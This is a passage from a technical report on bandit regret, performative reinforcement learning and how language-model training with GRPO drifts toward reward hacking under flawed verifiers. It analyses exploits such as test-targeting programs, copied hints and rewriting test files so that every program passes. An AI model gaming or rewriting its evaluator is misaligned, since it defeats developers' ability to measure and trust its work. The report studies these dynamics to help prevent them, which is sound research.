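The same model fails if the true means are 18 and 20. It still predicts 3θ and θ, so the learner keeps choosing the first action and loses 2 per round. This learner could recover by dropping the linear model and averaging each action's rewards separately, because its data contain the correct information. In the bandit with the exploit, separate averages converge to 0.6 and 0.9, and even a better model of the observed rewards would not return the learner to the honest action.

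## Regret when past behaviour changes later rewards

Regret compares the learner's reward with what some fixed action would have earned. When earlier actions affect later rewards, this comparison can be made in two ways. Ordinary regret keeps the actual history and replaces only the current action in each round. Policy regret replays the whole run with the fixed action, including how the environment would have responded. Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012), in *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary*, introduced policy regret because ordinary regret can be low even when playing the fixed action throughout would have earned much more.

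Let r_t(a_1, …, a_t) be the reward in round t, which may now depend on every action so far. Against a fixed action a,

ordinary regret = Σ_t r_t(a_1, …, a_{t−1}, a) − Σ_t r_t(a_1, …, a_t),

policy regret = Σ_t r_t(a, …, a) − Σ_t r_t(a_1, …, a_t).

Under both definitions, the learner's regret is the value for the best action a. The two definitions agree when rewards depend only on the current action. Otherwise, the benchmark in ordinary regret is impossible to achieve, because it assumes that the learner plays one sequence of actions while the environment reacts to another. A learner can also keep its ordinary regret low by making all rewards low. Suppose some action makes every reward in the next round 0. A learner that keeps playing this action then earns nothing, but no other choice would have earned more in any single round, so its ordinary regret stops growing.

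### A trap in the first round

To prove that low policy regret cannot always be guaranteed, Arora and Dekel construct an adversary who knows the learner's algorithm. The adversary finds the action that the learner is most likely to play first. If the learner plays that action first, every later reward is 0. Otherwise, every later reward is 1.

After the first round, the current action doesn't affect the reward, so ordinary regret is zero. But if a learner's first action is the trap with probability p, its expected policy regret is p(T − 1), because starting with another action would have earned 1 in every later round. With two actions, p is at least 1/2, so the expected policy regret over 10,000 rounds is at least about 5,000. Every learner must choose a first action, so no algorithm has sublinear policy regret against all adversaries with unlimited memory. Hutter's example of heaven and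 hell has the same structure.

Some algorithms fail even without an irreversible first move. EXP3, a standard algorithm for rewards set by an adversary, has ordinary regret of order √T. Suppose an adversary simulates EXP3 and makes the loss from each action equal to the probability that EXP3 currently assigns to that action. EXP3 drifts towards playing all K actions equally often and loses 1/K per round. A learner that stuck to one action would lose far less, because the simulated EXP3 would respond to that action's losses by steadily lowering its probability.

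### Environments with a short memory

An adversary has memory m if the reward depends only on the current action and the m before it. Arora and colleagues show that any ordinary bandit algorithm can then achieve low policy regret with a simple change. The learner divides the run into batches of τ rounds, with τ greater than m, and plays a single action throughout each batch. The bandit algorithm chooses that action and receives the batch's average reward as one observation. After the first m rounds of a batch, the current action and the m before it are all the same, so the remaining rewards are what the learner would have earned by always playing that action.

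If the original algorithm has ordinary regret R(J) over J rounds, the batched version has policy regret of at most

τ·R(T/τ) + mT/τ + τ.

Longer batches increase the first term because the learner makes fewer decisions, but they reduce the second because fewer rounds are misleading. When R(J) is of order √J, the best batch length is of order T^(1/3), and policy regret is of order T^(2/3). For EXP3, the leading term is (m + 1)·(7K log K)^(1/3)·T^(2/3). With two actions, a memory of one round and a million rounds, this gives batches of about 47 rounds and a bound of about 42,700, compared with about 3,100 for ordinary regret.

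The learner does not need to know the memory length m, provided that its batches are longer than m, but the regret bound grows in proportion to m. A learner that knows m can ignore the first m rounds of each batch and choose the batch length τ based on m, which reduces the dependence to m^(1/3). Even this bound becomes linear in T once the memory is as long as the run.

Dekel, Ding and colleagues (2013), in *Bandits with Switching Costs*, proved that the T^(2/3) rate is unavoidable up to logarithmic factors. Their adversary sets the underlying rewards in advance, and past behaviour matters only through a penalty of 1 whenever the learner changes action. One action is always slightly better than the rest, but the rewards of all the actions rise and fall together. The learner sees only one reward per round, so it can tell a good action from a good moment only by switching and comparing the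 rewards before and after. *Online Learning with Switching Costs and Other Adaptive Adversaries* (2013) explains the resulting tradeoff. If the best action is better by T^(−1/3), finding it takes about T^(2/3) switches, while never finding it loses T^(−1/3) per round. Over a million rounds, the regret is about 10,000 either way.

Dekel and Ding needed to keep the shared fluctuation between 0 and 1 without letting the learner average it away. They gave each round the value of an earlier round plus fresh noise. The earlier round's number is the current one with the last 1 in its binary form changed to 0, so round 180 builds on round 176. Each value then contains at most about log₂ T noise terms, which limits how far the values drift. At most about log₂ T of the links between rounds and their earlier rounds cross any given moment, which limits how much the learner can discover from one switch.

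*Optimal Bandits with Switching Costs* (Gan, 2026) shows that the best possible regret rate with switching costs is K^(1/3)·T^(2/3)/(log(T/K))^(2/3) when the number of rounds T is much larger than the number of actions K. Playing one action throughout every batch is therefore slightly suboptimal. Gan's algorithm switches at a random point inside a batch and gives more weight to the rewards observed close to the switch. For two actions and a million rounds, this improves the rate by a factor of about 5.6, ignoring constants.

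If the learner could see every action's reward in each round, regret with switching costs would fall to order √T, but this feedback does not help against every adversary with a short memory. Feng and Loh (2018), in *Online learning with graph-structured feedback against adaptive adversaries*, combine a switching cost with a one-round delay, so each round's loss comes from the previous action. All current actions then have the same delayed loss, apart from the switching cost, and seeing them all is no more informative than seeing one. Policy regret is again at least of order T^(2/3), up to a logarithmic factor.

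### When the two regrets conflict

Low policy regret does not imply low ordinary regret. *Policy Regret in Repeated Games* (Arora, Dinitz and colleagues, 2018) gives an example where a learner cannot have both. Repeating an action for the third time in a row gives a reward of 1/2. Switching after two identical actions gives a larger reward, but the reward is 0 in any round where the previous two actions differ.

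Say that the switch pays 0.9 and there are two actions, A and B. Always playing A earns 0.5 per round and has no policy regret. But in each round B would have paid 0.9, so ordinary regret grows by 0.4 per round. The sequence A, A, B, B, repeated, earns only 0.45 per round and so has linear policy regret, although its ordinary regret is negative. (In the published sketch of the proof, the switch pays 1. The repeating sequence then also earns 0.5 per round and has no regret of either kind, so the example needs a payoff below 1.)

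This conflict disappears in some repeated games where the opponent is also a self-interested learner. *Policy Regret in Repeated Games* shows that if both players use stable algorithms with low ordinary regret, both also have low policy regret. An algorithm is stable if different observations in the last m rounds would barely change its action probabilities. For EXP3, stability adds a term of order m√T. However, play with no policy regret can still have ordinary regret.

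The result uses a weaker definition of policy regret, which replaces only the learner's last m actions, with m much smaller than √T. An opponent that adapts slowly over the whole run might have behaved quite differently by the end if the learner had acted differently from the start, and this definition does not measure that difference.

### True rewards, damaged environments and damaged evaluators

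The corruption bounds for bandits assume that each action's true mean is fixed and that only the observations are corrupted. Always playing the best action would then earn μ*·T in true reward, whatever the adversary did to the observations. Regret on true rewards therefore equals policy regret, both for a fixed loophole and for strong corruption by an adversary with unlimited memory.

The two kinds of regret differ if an action changes the true rewards. Suppose that the first use of the exploit damages the code base, after which honest attempts succeed only 20% of the time. Both actions then have a true mean of 0.2. A learner that tries the exploit in the first round has no further regret if regret is measured against each round's current means. If it had been honest throughout, it would have earned an average of 0.6 per round, so its policy regret is about 4,000 over 10,000 rounds.

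Suppose instead that the exploit permanently damages the evaluator by rewriting the tests so that every later program passes. The actions' true means are still 0.6 and 0.2, and regret on true rewards still ranks them correctly. But both actions now have an observed reward of 1, so ordinary regret on observed rewards is zero whichever actions the learner chooses. A learner that has not yet identified the honest action never will. If it then plays each action half of the time, it loses about 2,000 in true reward.

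### Environments that respond to the policy

Under policy regret, the environment reacts to individual actions, while in performative reinforcement learning it reacts to the whole policy. The idea comes from *Performative Prediction* (2020), which studies predictions that change the data they are about. *Performative Reinforcement Learning* (Mandal, Triantafyllou and Radanovic, 2022) extended it to MDPs whose rewards and transitions both depend on the deployed policy.

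Let V(π′, π) be the expected return of policy π′ in the environment that results from deploying π. A policy π is performatively stable if V(π, π) ≥ V(π′, π) for every π′. It then has no ordinary regret against other policies, so a learner has no reason to change it while the environment stays the same. A policy π is performatively optimal, and so has no policy regret, if V(π, π) ≥ V(π′, π′) for every π′, where each policy is evaluated in the environment it would produce.

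The difference appears in the bandit with an honest action and an exploit when the developer tightens the tests as the exploit becomes more common. Let θ be the exploit's share of play, and let the exploit's observed mean reward be 0.9 − 0.6θ. The true means stay at 0.6 for the honest action and 0.2 for the exploit.

| Policy | Share of exploit | Observed mean of exploit | Average observed reward | Average true reward |
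|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always honest | 0 | 0.90 | 0.600 | 0.6 |
| Performatively optimal | 1/4 | 0.75 | 0.638 | 0.5 |
| Performatively stable | 1/2 | 0.60 | 0.600 | 0.4 |
| Always exploit | 1 | 0.30 | 0.300 | 0.2 |

When the learner uses the exploit half the time, both actions have an observed mean of 0.6, so no change looks worthwhile and the policy is stable. The optimal policy, meaning the one that maximises the reward the learner receives, uses the exploit only a quarter of the time, which keeps the tests lax enough for the exploit to earn a high reward. In true reward, the optimal policy loses 1,000 over 10,000 rounds and the stable one loses 2,000. Mandal and colleagues have a similar example in which the stable policy earns a reward of 1/2 per step and the optimal one slightly more.

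### Retraining towards a stable policy

Repeated retraining, the obvious method, never settles on a policy in the example. The learner finds the best policy for the current environment, deploys it, observes the new environment and starts again. When the learner is honest, the exploit's observed mean reward is 0.9, so the learner switches to it entirely. That mean then drops to 0.3, and the learner switches back.

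To obtain convergence, Mandal and colleagues assume that rewards and transitions change by at most a constant times the change in how often the policy takes each action in each state, counting later steps for less. They also subtract λ/2 times the sum of the squares of these discounted frequencies from the learner's objective, which discourages the learner from concentrating on a single action. If λ is large enough relative to the constant, retraining converges to a stable policy for the penalised problem.

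Suppose each later step in the example counts 0.9 times as much as the one before. With λ = 0.06, retraining from an honest start gives exploit shares of 0.75, 0.375, 0.56, approaching 1/2. Any λ above 0.03 would work, but the theorem requires λ to be above about 10,000. A penalty that large would keep the policy within five millionths of an even split between the two actions, whatever their rewards. The theorem's constants are worst-case ones, but they make its guarantee of little practical use in this example.

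Later work extended the approach to larger problems, several agents and corrupted data. Mandal and Radanović (2024), in *Performative Reinforcement Learning with Linear Markov Decision Process*, proved convergence for linear MDPs. Their finite-data result also assumes that the data adequately cover the relevant behaviour. Sahitaj, Sasnauskas and colleagues (2025), in *Independent Learning in Performative Markov Potential Games*, found approximately stable equilibria for several agents, again under a sensitivity assumption. *On Corruption-Robustness in Performative Reinforcement Learning* (2025) considers corrupted data in an environment that also responds to the policy, and its target is still a stable policy.

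### Sensitivity assumptions in 2025 and 2026

Two recent methods aim for the optimal policy instead. The method in *Achieve Performatively Optimal Policy for Performative Reinforcement Learning* (Chen and Huang, 2025) deploys slightly different policies and compares their returns to estimate which direction improves the performative value. In polynomial time, it reaches the optimum of an entropy-regularised problem, where the learner gets a bonus for randomising. Chen and Huang assume that rewards and transitions change smoothly with the policy, that every policy visits every state often enough, and that the regularisation is strong relative to the environment's response. A patch that suddenly closes a loophole would violate the smoothness assumption.

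Basu, Das and colleagues (2025), in *Performative Policy Gradient*, add terms to the usual policy gradient for the policy's effect on rewards and transitions. They describe the result as convergence to performatively optimal policies, but their theorems allow a gap from the optimum that does not shrink with more training. For one class of environments, the bound on this gap is R/(1 − γ), half the range of possible returns, where rewards lie between −R and R and γ is the discount factor. In their gridworld experiment, the method did much better than this bound suggests. Its average return was about 18 after 1,000 iterations, while one method designed for stability stayed near 0.

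Mandal (2026), in *Local and Global Stability in Performative Reinforcement Learning*, drops most of the sensitivity assumptions by letting the learner pick a policy at random from a mixture at the start of each episode. The mixture consists of the policies an online learning algorithm produces in successive rounds. It becomes stable up to a remaining gap of γε_P/(1 − γ)³, where ε_P limits how far the transitions can move from some reference. The result requires no condition on how the rewards change, so if only the rewards respond to the policy, the gap vanishes even when they change abruptly.

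When transitions do respond, the bound weakens quickly. With γ = 0.9 and ε_P = 0.01, the bound is 9, while the maximum return is 10. Mandal also proves a lower bound for learners that see a limited number of trajectories, but it is only about 0.011 for the same values. A separate example shows that a gap of order ε_P² can remain even with unlimited data. No assumption about the environment is necessary if the learner needs only local stability, a weaker condition tested against small changes to the deployed policies.

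An evaluator that changes only the rewards is the favourable case for this theorem. Even then, the theorem offers little protection against reward hacking, because stability is still defined by observed rewards and does not account for how alternative policies would change the environment. In the example with the tightening tests, the only stable mixture plays the exploit half of the time.

### Patched and retrained evaluators

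The right model depends on how long the evaluator's changes last. If the developer permanently closes a loophole after n uses, the loophole adds a finite amount of corruption. In the running example, 100 uses add 70 units of corruption and 40 units of true regret. The ordinary corruption bounds then apply, with a corruption budget that grows with the number of loopholes rather than the length of the run. The learner must still be able to return to the honest action after the patch, and successive elimination cannot do so if it has already eliminated that action.

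An evaluator that responds only to the last m outputs has a bounded memory, and batching can then help with true rewards as well as observed ones. Suppose the tests tighten as before, but in response to the exploit's share of the last m rounds. If a learner keeps playing the exploit for a batch much longer than m, the observed mean falls to 0.3, half the honest action's 0.6, so the bandit algorithm learns to prefer the honest action.

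This works because the exploit's error-to-gap ratio falls to 0.25 once the evaluator has fully responded, so sublinear policy regret on observed rewards implies sublinear regret on true rewards. If the tighter tests lowered the exploit's observed mean only to 0.7, the ratio would be 1.25, and batching would lead the learner to choose the exploit.

*Performative Reinforcement Learning in Gradually Shifting Environments* (Rank, Triantafyllou and colleagues, 2024) presents a model that is closer to evaluators that developers retrain gradually. The new environment depends on both the deployed policy and the previous environment. The influence of the past shrinks by at least a constant factor at each step, so the environment settles if the learner keeps its policy fixed. One of the paper's methods, delayed repeated retraining, waits for the environment to settle before updating the policy, much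 as batching does. Another method also reuses data from earlier deployments, and it converged significantly faster in the paper's simulations.

The assumption of steady forgetting is reasonable for an evaluator that developers retrain mainly on recent outputs. It is less suitable for one they retrain on everything collected so far, because early data then lose influence only as the dataset grows. After 10,000 outputs, the first 100 still make up 1% of the data, whereas an influence that halved with each batch of 100 would have practically disappeared. The assumption also rules out traps, in which a policy disables the evaluator for good or does damage that no later patch repairs. If such traps are possible, the linear lower bound of Arora and colleagues applies whatever the batch length.

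## How a policy shifts toward errors it can trigger

A regret bound holds against the worst adversary that its assumptions allow, but a developer who trains a language model on a flawed test suite has one verifier and one learning algorithm. The developer wants to know whether the policy will drift toward incorrect programs that the tests accept. Three analyses from 2026 study this drift by tracking how the probability of each kind of output changes with each update. Their predictions differ because they make different assumptions about the errors and the policy.

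### Training on verifier rewards

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains a language model on the verdicts of an automatic check, such as a comparison with an answer key or a run of unit tests. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, review 58 studies of what happens when the check makes mistakes. Most of the theory concerns an algorithm called Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). The model writes a group of responses to the same prompt, the verifier gives each a reward of 1 or 0, and each response then receives an advantage:

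advantage = (its reward − the group's mean reward) / the standard deviation of the group's rewards.

The update makes responses with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. If the verifier accepts two responses out of eight, the accepted ones get an advantage of about 1.73 and the rejected ones get about −0.58. If it accepts all eight or none, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that prompt.

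GRPO subtracts the group's mean reward from each reward, which removes an error only if the error raises all rewards in the group equally. Gupta and Joshi point out that GRPO amplifies whatever the verifier accepts, including false positives.

### When the error rates stay constant

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, asked whether verifier errors only slow learning down or can also reverse it. They assume that the verifier accepts every wrong response with the same probability, the false-positive rate (FPR), and rejects every correct one with the same probability, the false-negative rate (FNR). The Youden index is then J = 1 − FPR − FNR. (It has nothing to do with the return J(π) in the definition of hackability.)

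Let w be the probability that the model's response to a given prompt is wrong. The verifier accepts a response with probability

A = (1 − w)(1 − FNR) + w·FPR = 1 − FNR − J·w.

A correct response earns 1 − FNR on average, which is J·w above A. A wrong response earns FPR, which is J·(1 − w) below A. The two therefore differ by J, and GRPO divides this difference by the standard deviation σ = √(A(1 − A)). With small steps and large groups, the probability of a wrong response changes at the rate

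dw/dt = −η·(J/σ)·w²(1 − w)²,

where η is the learning rate. One factor of w(1 − w) reflects how often correct and wrong responses meet in a comparison. The other appears because a probability close to 0 or 1 barely moves when the underlying parameter changes.

Every factor except J is positive, so the outcome depends on the sign of J. The probability of a wrong response falls toward zero if J is positive, rises toward one if J is negative, and does not change systematically if J is zero. The same holds when there are many correct and wrong responses. A response with zero probability stays at zero, so a model cannot learn this way to solve a problem it never solves or to use an exploit it never samples.

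Rad and colleagues tested this by training Qwen2.5-3B, a small language model, on about 10,000 Python problems. They scored each program with a full set of tests, then flipped the verdict with chosen probabilities. Before training, the model solved about 12.8% of the validation problems. The table gives the average over five runs after 1,410 updates.

| J | FPR | FNR | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
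| 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0 | 0.7 | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 0.7 | 0 | 14.6% |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.2% |

The sign of J predicts the direction in every row. The theory also implies that all runs with positive J reach the same final accuracy if they train for long enough. As Rad and colleagues acknowledge, the experiment doesn't settle that claim, because it stopped while the noisier runs were still much less accurate.

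The two rows with J = 0.3 differ, and the paper's explanation seems to predict the opposite difference. Late in training, the formula makes w shrink like 1/t² if there are no false negatives and like 1/t if there are some, so the run with only false positives should eventually do better, but in the experiment it did worse. The standard deviation σ is a better explanation because it matters from the start. For a prompt that the model solves 12.8% of the time, σ is about 0.19 with only false negatives and 0.44 with only false positives. Under the formula, the run with only false negatives therefore learns more than twice as fast.

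Many developers also add a KL penalty, which grows as the policy moves away from its starting model. It uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ. With this penalty, w settles where the effect of the reward balances the effect of the penalty. A smaller J leaves w closer to its starting value, so even random errors lower the final accuracy.

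*When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) compared training across three model families on real test suites, whose gaps were not deliberately injected, with J well above zero. The share of false positives did not grow in any family, which is consistent with the theory. But the theory also predicts that wrong programs die out, and the share declined in only one family. It stayed flat in the other two, even in a continuation that trained for twice as long.

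### When errors depend on the response

When the false-positive rate is constant, every wrong response has the same chance of being accepted. Gupta and Joshi call such errors random. A systematic error depends on some property of the response, such as a keyword or a format, and a policy can learn to produce that property. Some properties are easier to learn than others. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026), a verifier that accepted wrong answers within a range of lengths had a false-positive rate below 0.3 throughout most runs. The rate reached about 0.5 in some settings, usually when the range was wide. It was also consistently higher when the range was close to the length the model's answers settled at anyway.

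The error in the bandit with an honest action and an exploit is systematic. If the tests accept every correct program, they reject every wrong program from the honest action but accept seven out of eight wrong programs from the exploit.

The calculation that follows is this report's own, and it is an idealisation. It uses replicator dynamics, a model from evolutionary biology in which a type spreads at a rate equal to its advantage over the average. If x is the exploit's share of the policy's outputs, then

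dx/dt = x(1 − x)·(0.9 − 0.6).

The log-odds of the exploit, log(x/(1 − x)), grow at a constant rate of 0.3. Going from a share of 1% to 99% takes them from −4.6 to 4.6, which needs about 31 units of time. (The learning rate determines how many updates make up one unit.)

| Time | Exploit share | Acceptance rate | True accuracy | FPR | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 0.603 | 0.596 | 0.02 | 0.98 |
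| 10 | 17% | 0.651 | 0.533 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| 15.3 | 50% | 0.750 | 0.400 | 0.58 | 0.42 |
| 20 | 80% | 0.841 | 0.279 | 0.78 | 0.22 |
| 30.6 | 99% | 0.897 | 0.204 | 0.87 | 0.13 |

True accuracy falls by about two thirds, and from then on true regret grows linearly. J must stay positive throughout here, because the tests accept every correct program and reject at least some wrong ones.

J is a poor guide because it compares correct outputs with wrong ones, while the policy can choose only how to try to write the program, not whether the result is correct. An honest attempt that fails lowers the probability of trying honestly, even though the verifier was right to reject it. If honest attempts succeeded 95% of the time, the exploit's log-odds would fall at a rate of 0.05 and the exploit would die out under the same tests. Exploits are therefore most dangerous on problems that the model cannot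 yet solve reliably.

The error-to-gap ratio ρ correctly predicts whether the policy shifts toward an action. The log-odds of an action with gap Δ, relative to a best action whose reward is accurate, grow at the rate (ρ − 1)·Δ. The exploit has ρ = 1.75 and Δ = 0.4, so its log-odds grow at a rate of 0.75 × 0.4 = 0.3. If its observed mean were 0.5, ρ would be 0.75 and its log-odds would fall at a rate of 0.1.

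Training also partly determines J. A developer auditing the initial policy's outputs would find a false-positive rate below 2% and could reasonably expect steady improvement. The tests stay the same during training, but their false-positive rate rises to 87% because the policy produces more of the wrong programs that pass.

GRPO would move the policy in the same direction at a different pace. It has the extra factor x(1 − x) from Rad and colleagues' formula, which slows down rare actions in particular. The exploit's log-odds would grow nearly 30 times more slowly at a share of 1% than at 50%. With a limited number of updates, a rare exploit might stay rare, and a developer could not tell from the acceptance rate that the policy was moving toward it.

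### What makes the hacked share grow

Replicator dynamics change each action's probability according to its own reward. In a neural network, a step that makes one response more likely also changes the probabilities of many others. Moya and colleagues derive a growth condition that accounts for this. They assume that a fixed verifier accepts every correct response and that training follows the exact gradient of the acceptance rate. Each response is then correct, rejected, or a hack, which is a wrong response that the verifier accepts.

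Let P be the probability of acceptance and h the hacked share, which is the fraction of accepted responses that are hacks. Let s_G, s_H and s_N be the gradients of the log-probabilities of correct, hacked and rejected responses. Each points in the direction in which a change of the model's parameters raises that group's probability fastest. The log-odds of the hacked share, log(h/(1 − h)), change at the rate

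P(1 − P)·[(s_H − s_G)·(s_G − s_N) + h·|s_H − s_G|²].

The hacked share grows exactly when the expression in square brackets is positive.

Its second term, called hack bias, is never negative. Hacks earn reward, so they contribute to the gradient in proportion to their share of the accepted responses.

The first term, correctness-to-hack leakage, is positive if the changes that favour correct responses over rejected ones also favour hacks over correct responses. For example, a model may learn to pay closer attention to the tests shown in the prompt. That helps it write correct programs, but it might help even more with programs that target those tests. Leakage can also be negative, and if it is negative enough to outweigh hack bias, the hacked share falls.

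The simplest case has one hack and one correct response, each with its own parameter. The rate is then (1 − P)·(p_H − p_G), where p_H and p_G are their respective probabilities. Both responses earn the same reward, so the more probable one increases its lead. For example, the hacked share shrinks if the correct response has probability 0.3 and the hack has 0.2, and it grows if those probabilities are swapped.

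In the bandit with the exploit, both terms are positive. At an exploit share of 1%, hack bias accounts for about 93% of the growth. A little leakage occurs because the exploit makes up a slightly larger part of correct programs than of rejected ones, so even pushing the policy toward correct programs slightly favours the exploit.

A growing hacked share does not necessarily mean that the model is getting worse. The probability of a correct response is P(1 − h), which can rise if acceptance grows quickly enough. Moya and colleagues prove that training produces reward hacking in the sense of Skalse and colleagues if and only if, at some moment,

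P·(dh/dt) > (1 − h)·(dP/dt).

The left side is the correctness lost because hacks displace correct responses, and the right side is the correctness gained because the verifier accepts more responses overall.

Moya and colleagues illustrate this with a small bandit in which every probability can be computed exactly. The initial acceptance rate was two thirds. With an initial hacked share of 0.5, correctness fell from the start. With 0.3 it rose for a while and then fell, and with 0.1 it rose throughout the run. But the initial share alone does not determine the outcome. In another set of runs, they kept it at 0.3 and changed only the features of the rejected responses. When leakage started out positive, correctness began to fall early. When leakage was negative, correctness fell later if leakage was weaker than hack bias, and did not fall if it was stronger. A developer who knows exactly how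 many accepted responses are hacks may therefore still be unable to predict how correctness will change during training.

The same pattern appeared in a language model, Qwen2-0.5B. The task was to replace each of six digits with a pair of digits according to a table, and the verifier checked only the last pair. The prompt included a hint with a correct last pair but an error in the earlier digits, so copying it would pass the verifier with a wrong answer. Training began with demonstrations of correct answers, copied hints and rejected answers. Over the next 20 rounds of GRPO, the acceptance rate on test prompts rose from 69.5% to 99.4%, while the share of correct answers fell from 30.5% to 2.2%. This happened in all five runs.

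At the start, 39.1% of the outputs were hacks and 69.5% were wrong, so the false-positive rate was about 0.56 and the Youden index, J, was 0.44. By the end, J was about 0.01. The model lost nearly all of its ability to do the task even though J was never negative. The demonstrations had already taught the model to copy the hint, so the experiment is evidence about how a known hack spreads, not about how a model discovers one.

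The growth condition describes one moment of training. The gradients change with the policy, so a hacked share that is growing now may later shrink. Moya and colleagues also leave out sampling noise, adaptive optimisers and changes to the verifier. The language-model run included the first two and still showed the predicted behaviour.

### The optimum under a KL penalty

There is also a theoretical argument that training should leave the hacked share alone. Li, Pandey and Chen (2026), in *Wrong the Same Way*, take it as their starting point. Suppose that training maximises the acceptance rate minus β times the KL divergence from the starting model. The best possible policy then gives response y to prompt x the probability

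π*(y | x) ∝ π₀(y | x)·exp(r(x, y)/β),

where π₀ is the starting model and r is the verifier's reward of 0 or 1. Every accepted response has its probability multiplied by the same factor, whether it is correct or not.

Suppose 30% of the starting model's answers are correct, 10% are wrong but accepted by the verifier, and the other 60% are rejected. With β = 0.5, the optimal policy gives 62% correct answers, 21% accepted wrong ones and 17% rejected ones. Both kinds of accepted answer roughly double, and a quarter of accepted answers are still wrong. That share stays the same even as β goes to zero, because this kind of training removes rejected answers without changing the proportions among accepted ones.

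This result holds for each prompt separately. The hacked share of accepted answers pooled across prompts can still change, because prompts the model used to fail contribute more accepted answers after training. In the experiments of Li and colleagues, filtering alone would raise the pooled share by 0.057.

The filter result differs from the calculation with the exploit, where the hacked share rises from about 1% to 77%, because the filter can adjust the probability of every individual response. It can keep the honest programs that work and discard the ones that don't. The policy in the two-action bandit can only choose between the two approaches, so failed honest programs lower the acceptance rate of the whole honest approach. If that policy maximised acceptance with a KL penalty of β = 0.1, the exploit's share at the optimum would be 17%, the same as at time 10 in the table. Real models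 are somewhere in between, since they can learn to avoid some failed attempts but cannot tell in advance exactly which programs will work.

### Wrong answers that many prompts accept

The filter result no longer applies in actual training, which takes gradient steps on parameters that all prompts share, often with little or no KL penalty. Li and colleagues use a known formula for how such a step changes the probability of an answer to a given prompt. The change is a sum over all prompts, and each prompt's contribution depends on how strongly its update carries over to the given prompt.

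Consider one particular wrong answer. Prompts where the verifier accepts it push its probability up. Prompts where the verifier rejects it push the probability down, because the answer scores below the average there. Each push is proportional to how often the model gives that answer on that prompt, since an answer that the model never gives produces no feedback. If the pushes carry over equally well and the model gives the answer equally often everywhere, the net effect from this channel has approximately the sign of

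u − V,

where u is the fraction of prompts that accept the answer and V is the policy's current acceptance rate. An answer that a quarter of the prompts accept loses ground when V is 0.5, and one that all prompts accept gains. V rises during training, so the same wrong answer can spread at first and decline later. If the model gives the answer more often on some prompts than on others, u has to be a weighted fraction, and what counts is how much of the model's tendency to make the mistake falls on prompts that accept it.

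Li and colleagues tested this in a setting small enough to compute every probability. The prompts were the 64 products of two numbers from 2 to 9, and the answers were the 100 two-digit strings. For each prompt, the verifier accepted the correct product and one designated string out of the 99 wrong ones. In some conditions every prompt had its own wrong string, and in others groups of prompts shared one, up to all 64 sharing the same string. An audit of the verifier alone would therefore give the same false-positive rate in all conditions.

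The policy was a two-layer transformer with about 100,000 parameters. Before reinforcement learning, Li and colleagues trained it on a mixture of correct answers, random strings and a small proportion of the designated wrong strings. After this stage, it was right 44% of the time, and its hacked share, averaged over prompts, was about 0.128. They then ran reinforcement learning for 400 steps with Adam, a standard optimiser, and repeated each condition with ten random seeds. They used the smallest learning rate that came within 0.001 of the best verifier reward, as a developer without access to the truth might.

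When each prompt had its own wrong string, the average hacked share fell to 0.025 and accuracy rose to 97%. When all prompts shared one wrong string, the average hacked share rose from 0.128 to 0.160 and accuracy was 84%. That rise is not reliable, because the ten runs ended anywhere between 0.02 and 0.56, and their median of 0.11 was below the starting value. At this learning rate, there is good evidence that training suppresses wrong answers specific to one prompt, but not that it amplifies ones shared by all prompts.

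The result depends heavily on the step size, as the average changes in the hacked share under Adam make clear.

| Learning rate | Each prompt accepts its own wrong answer | All prompts accept the same wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0003 | −0.103 | −0.051 |
| 0.001 | −0.102 | +0.028 |
| 0.003 | −0.098 | +0.600 |
| 0.01 | +0.210 | +0.869 |
| 0.03 | +0.331 | +0.651 (training diverged) |

At a learning rate of 0.003, all ten runs amplified the universal answer and all ten suppressed the isolated ones. The verifier's reward came close to the maximum at both 0.001 and 0.003, so a developer watching it would see almost no difference between them. At 0.01, even the isolated answers spread, and accuracy in that condition fell to 28%. Wider acceptance made hacking worse at every learning rate in the table, but whether hacking ended above or below its starting level also depended on the learning rate.

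The reversal was clearer with other training methods. With GRPO and groups of eight, the hacked share fell by 0.103 for isolated answers and rose by 0.663 for the universal one. The change became positive when the same wrong answer was accepted on about 27% of the prompts. With plain gradient descent, it became positive at about 7%, and when the answer was accepted on all prompts, the model ended up giving it every time.

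To check that shared parameters were responsible, Li and colleagues gave each prompt its own copy of the transformer, starting from the same weights. The effect of wider acceptance almost disappeared. Under the universal wrong answer, the copies' hacked share fell by 0.090 and their accuracy reached 96%.

Another experiment used the same starting model throughout and varied only which prompts accepted a given wrong string. This model gave the string about equally often on every prompt. Training suppressed the string even when half of the prompts accepted it, because rejections on the other half strongly pushed its probability down. In the main experiment, the starting model gave each wrong string mostly on the prompts that accepted it, so the string was rejected less often. How far a loophole spreads therefore depends on the model's initial behavior as well as on the verifier.

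A KL penalty pulls the policy back toward the filter result, which can preserve mistakes that ordinary training would remove. For isolated wrong answers, raising β to 0.3 cancelled the fall in the hacked share and lowered accuracy from 98% to 82%.

Li and colleagues also compared two ways of repairing a verifier that accepted one universal wrong string and a separate wrong string for each prompt. Removing the universal string eliminates as many errors as removing all the separate ones. At a learning rate of 0.003, accuracy was 38 percentage points higher after removing the universal string than after removing the separate ones. At 0.001 the difference was 8 points, and it was 6 for a policy with separate parameters for each prompt, so sharing parameters across prompts may have contributed very little at that rate.

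The formula for u − V covers only the part of the interaction between prompts that passes through identical answers. Li and colleagues found that the rest was about as large. The predicted sign matched the actual effect of the other prompts 70% of the time for individual prompts and 93% of the time for averages over each condition. The experiments used a tiny model and wrong answers that the researchers had planted.

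For larger models, the explanation is still a hypothesis. In a coding task, an output that happens to pass one weak test helps only on that problem, whereas overwriting the test file works on every problem. Li and colleagues suggest that this may be why studies of leaky test suites find little growth in hacking and studies of editable tests find a lot. The flat share of false positives in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* fits this only in part, because Li and colleagues' small model suppressed isolated errors instead of merely keeping them. Nobody has yet measured how much of a real language model's tendency to make a given mistake falls on the prompts that reward the mistake.

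## Training experiments with flawed verifiers

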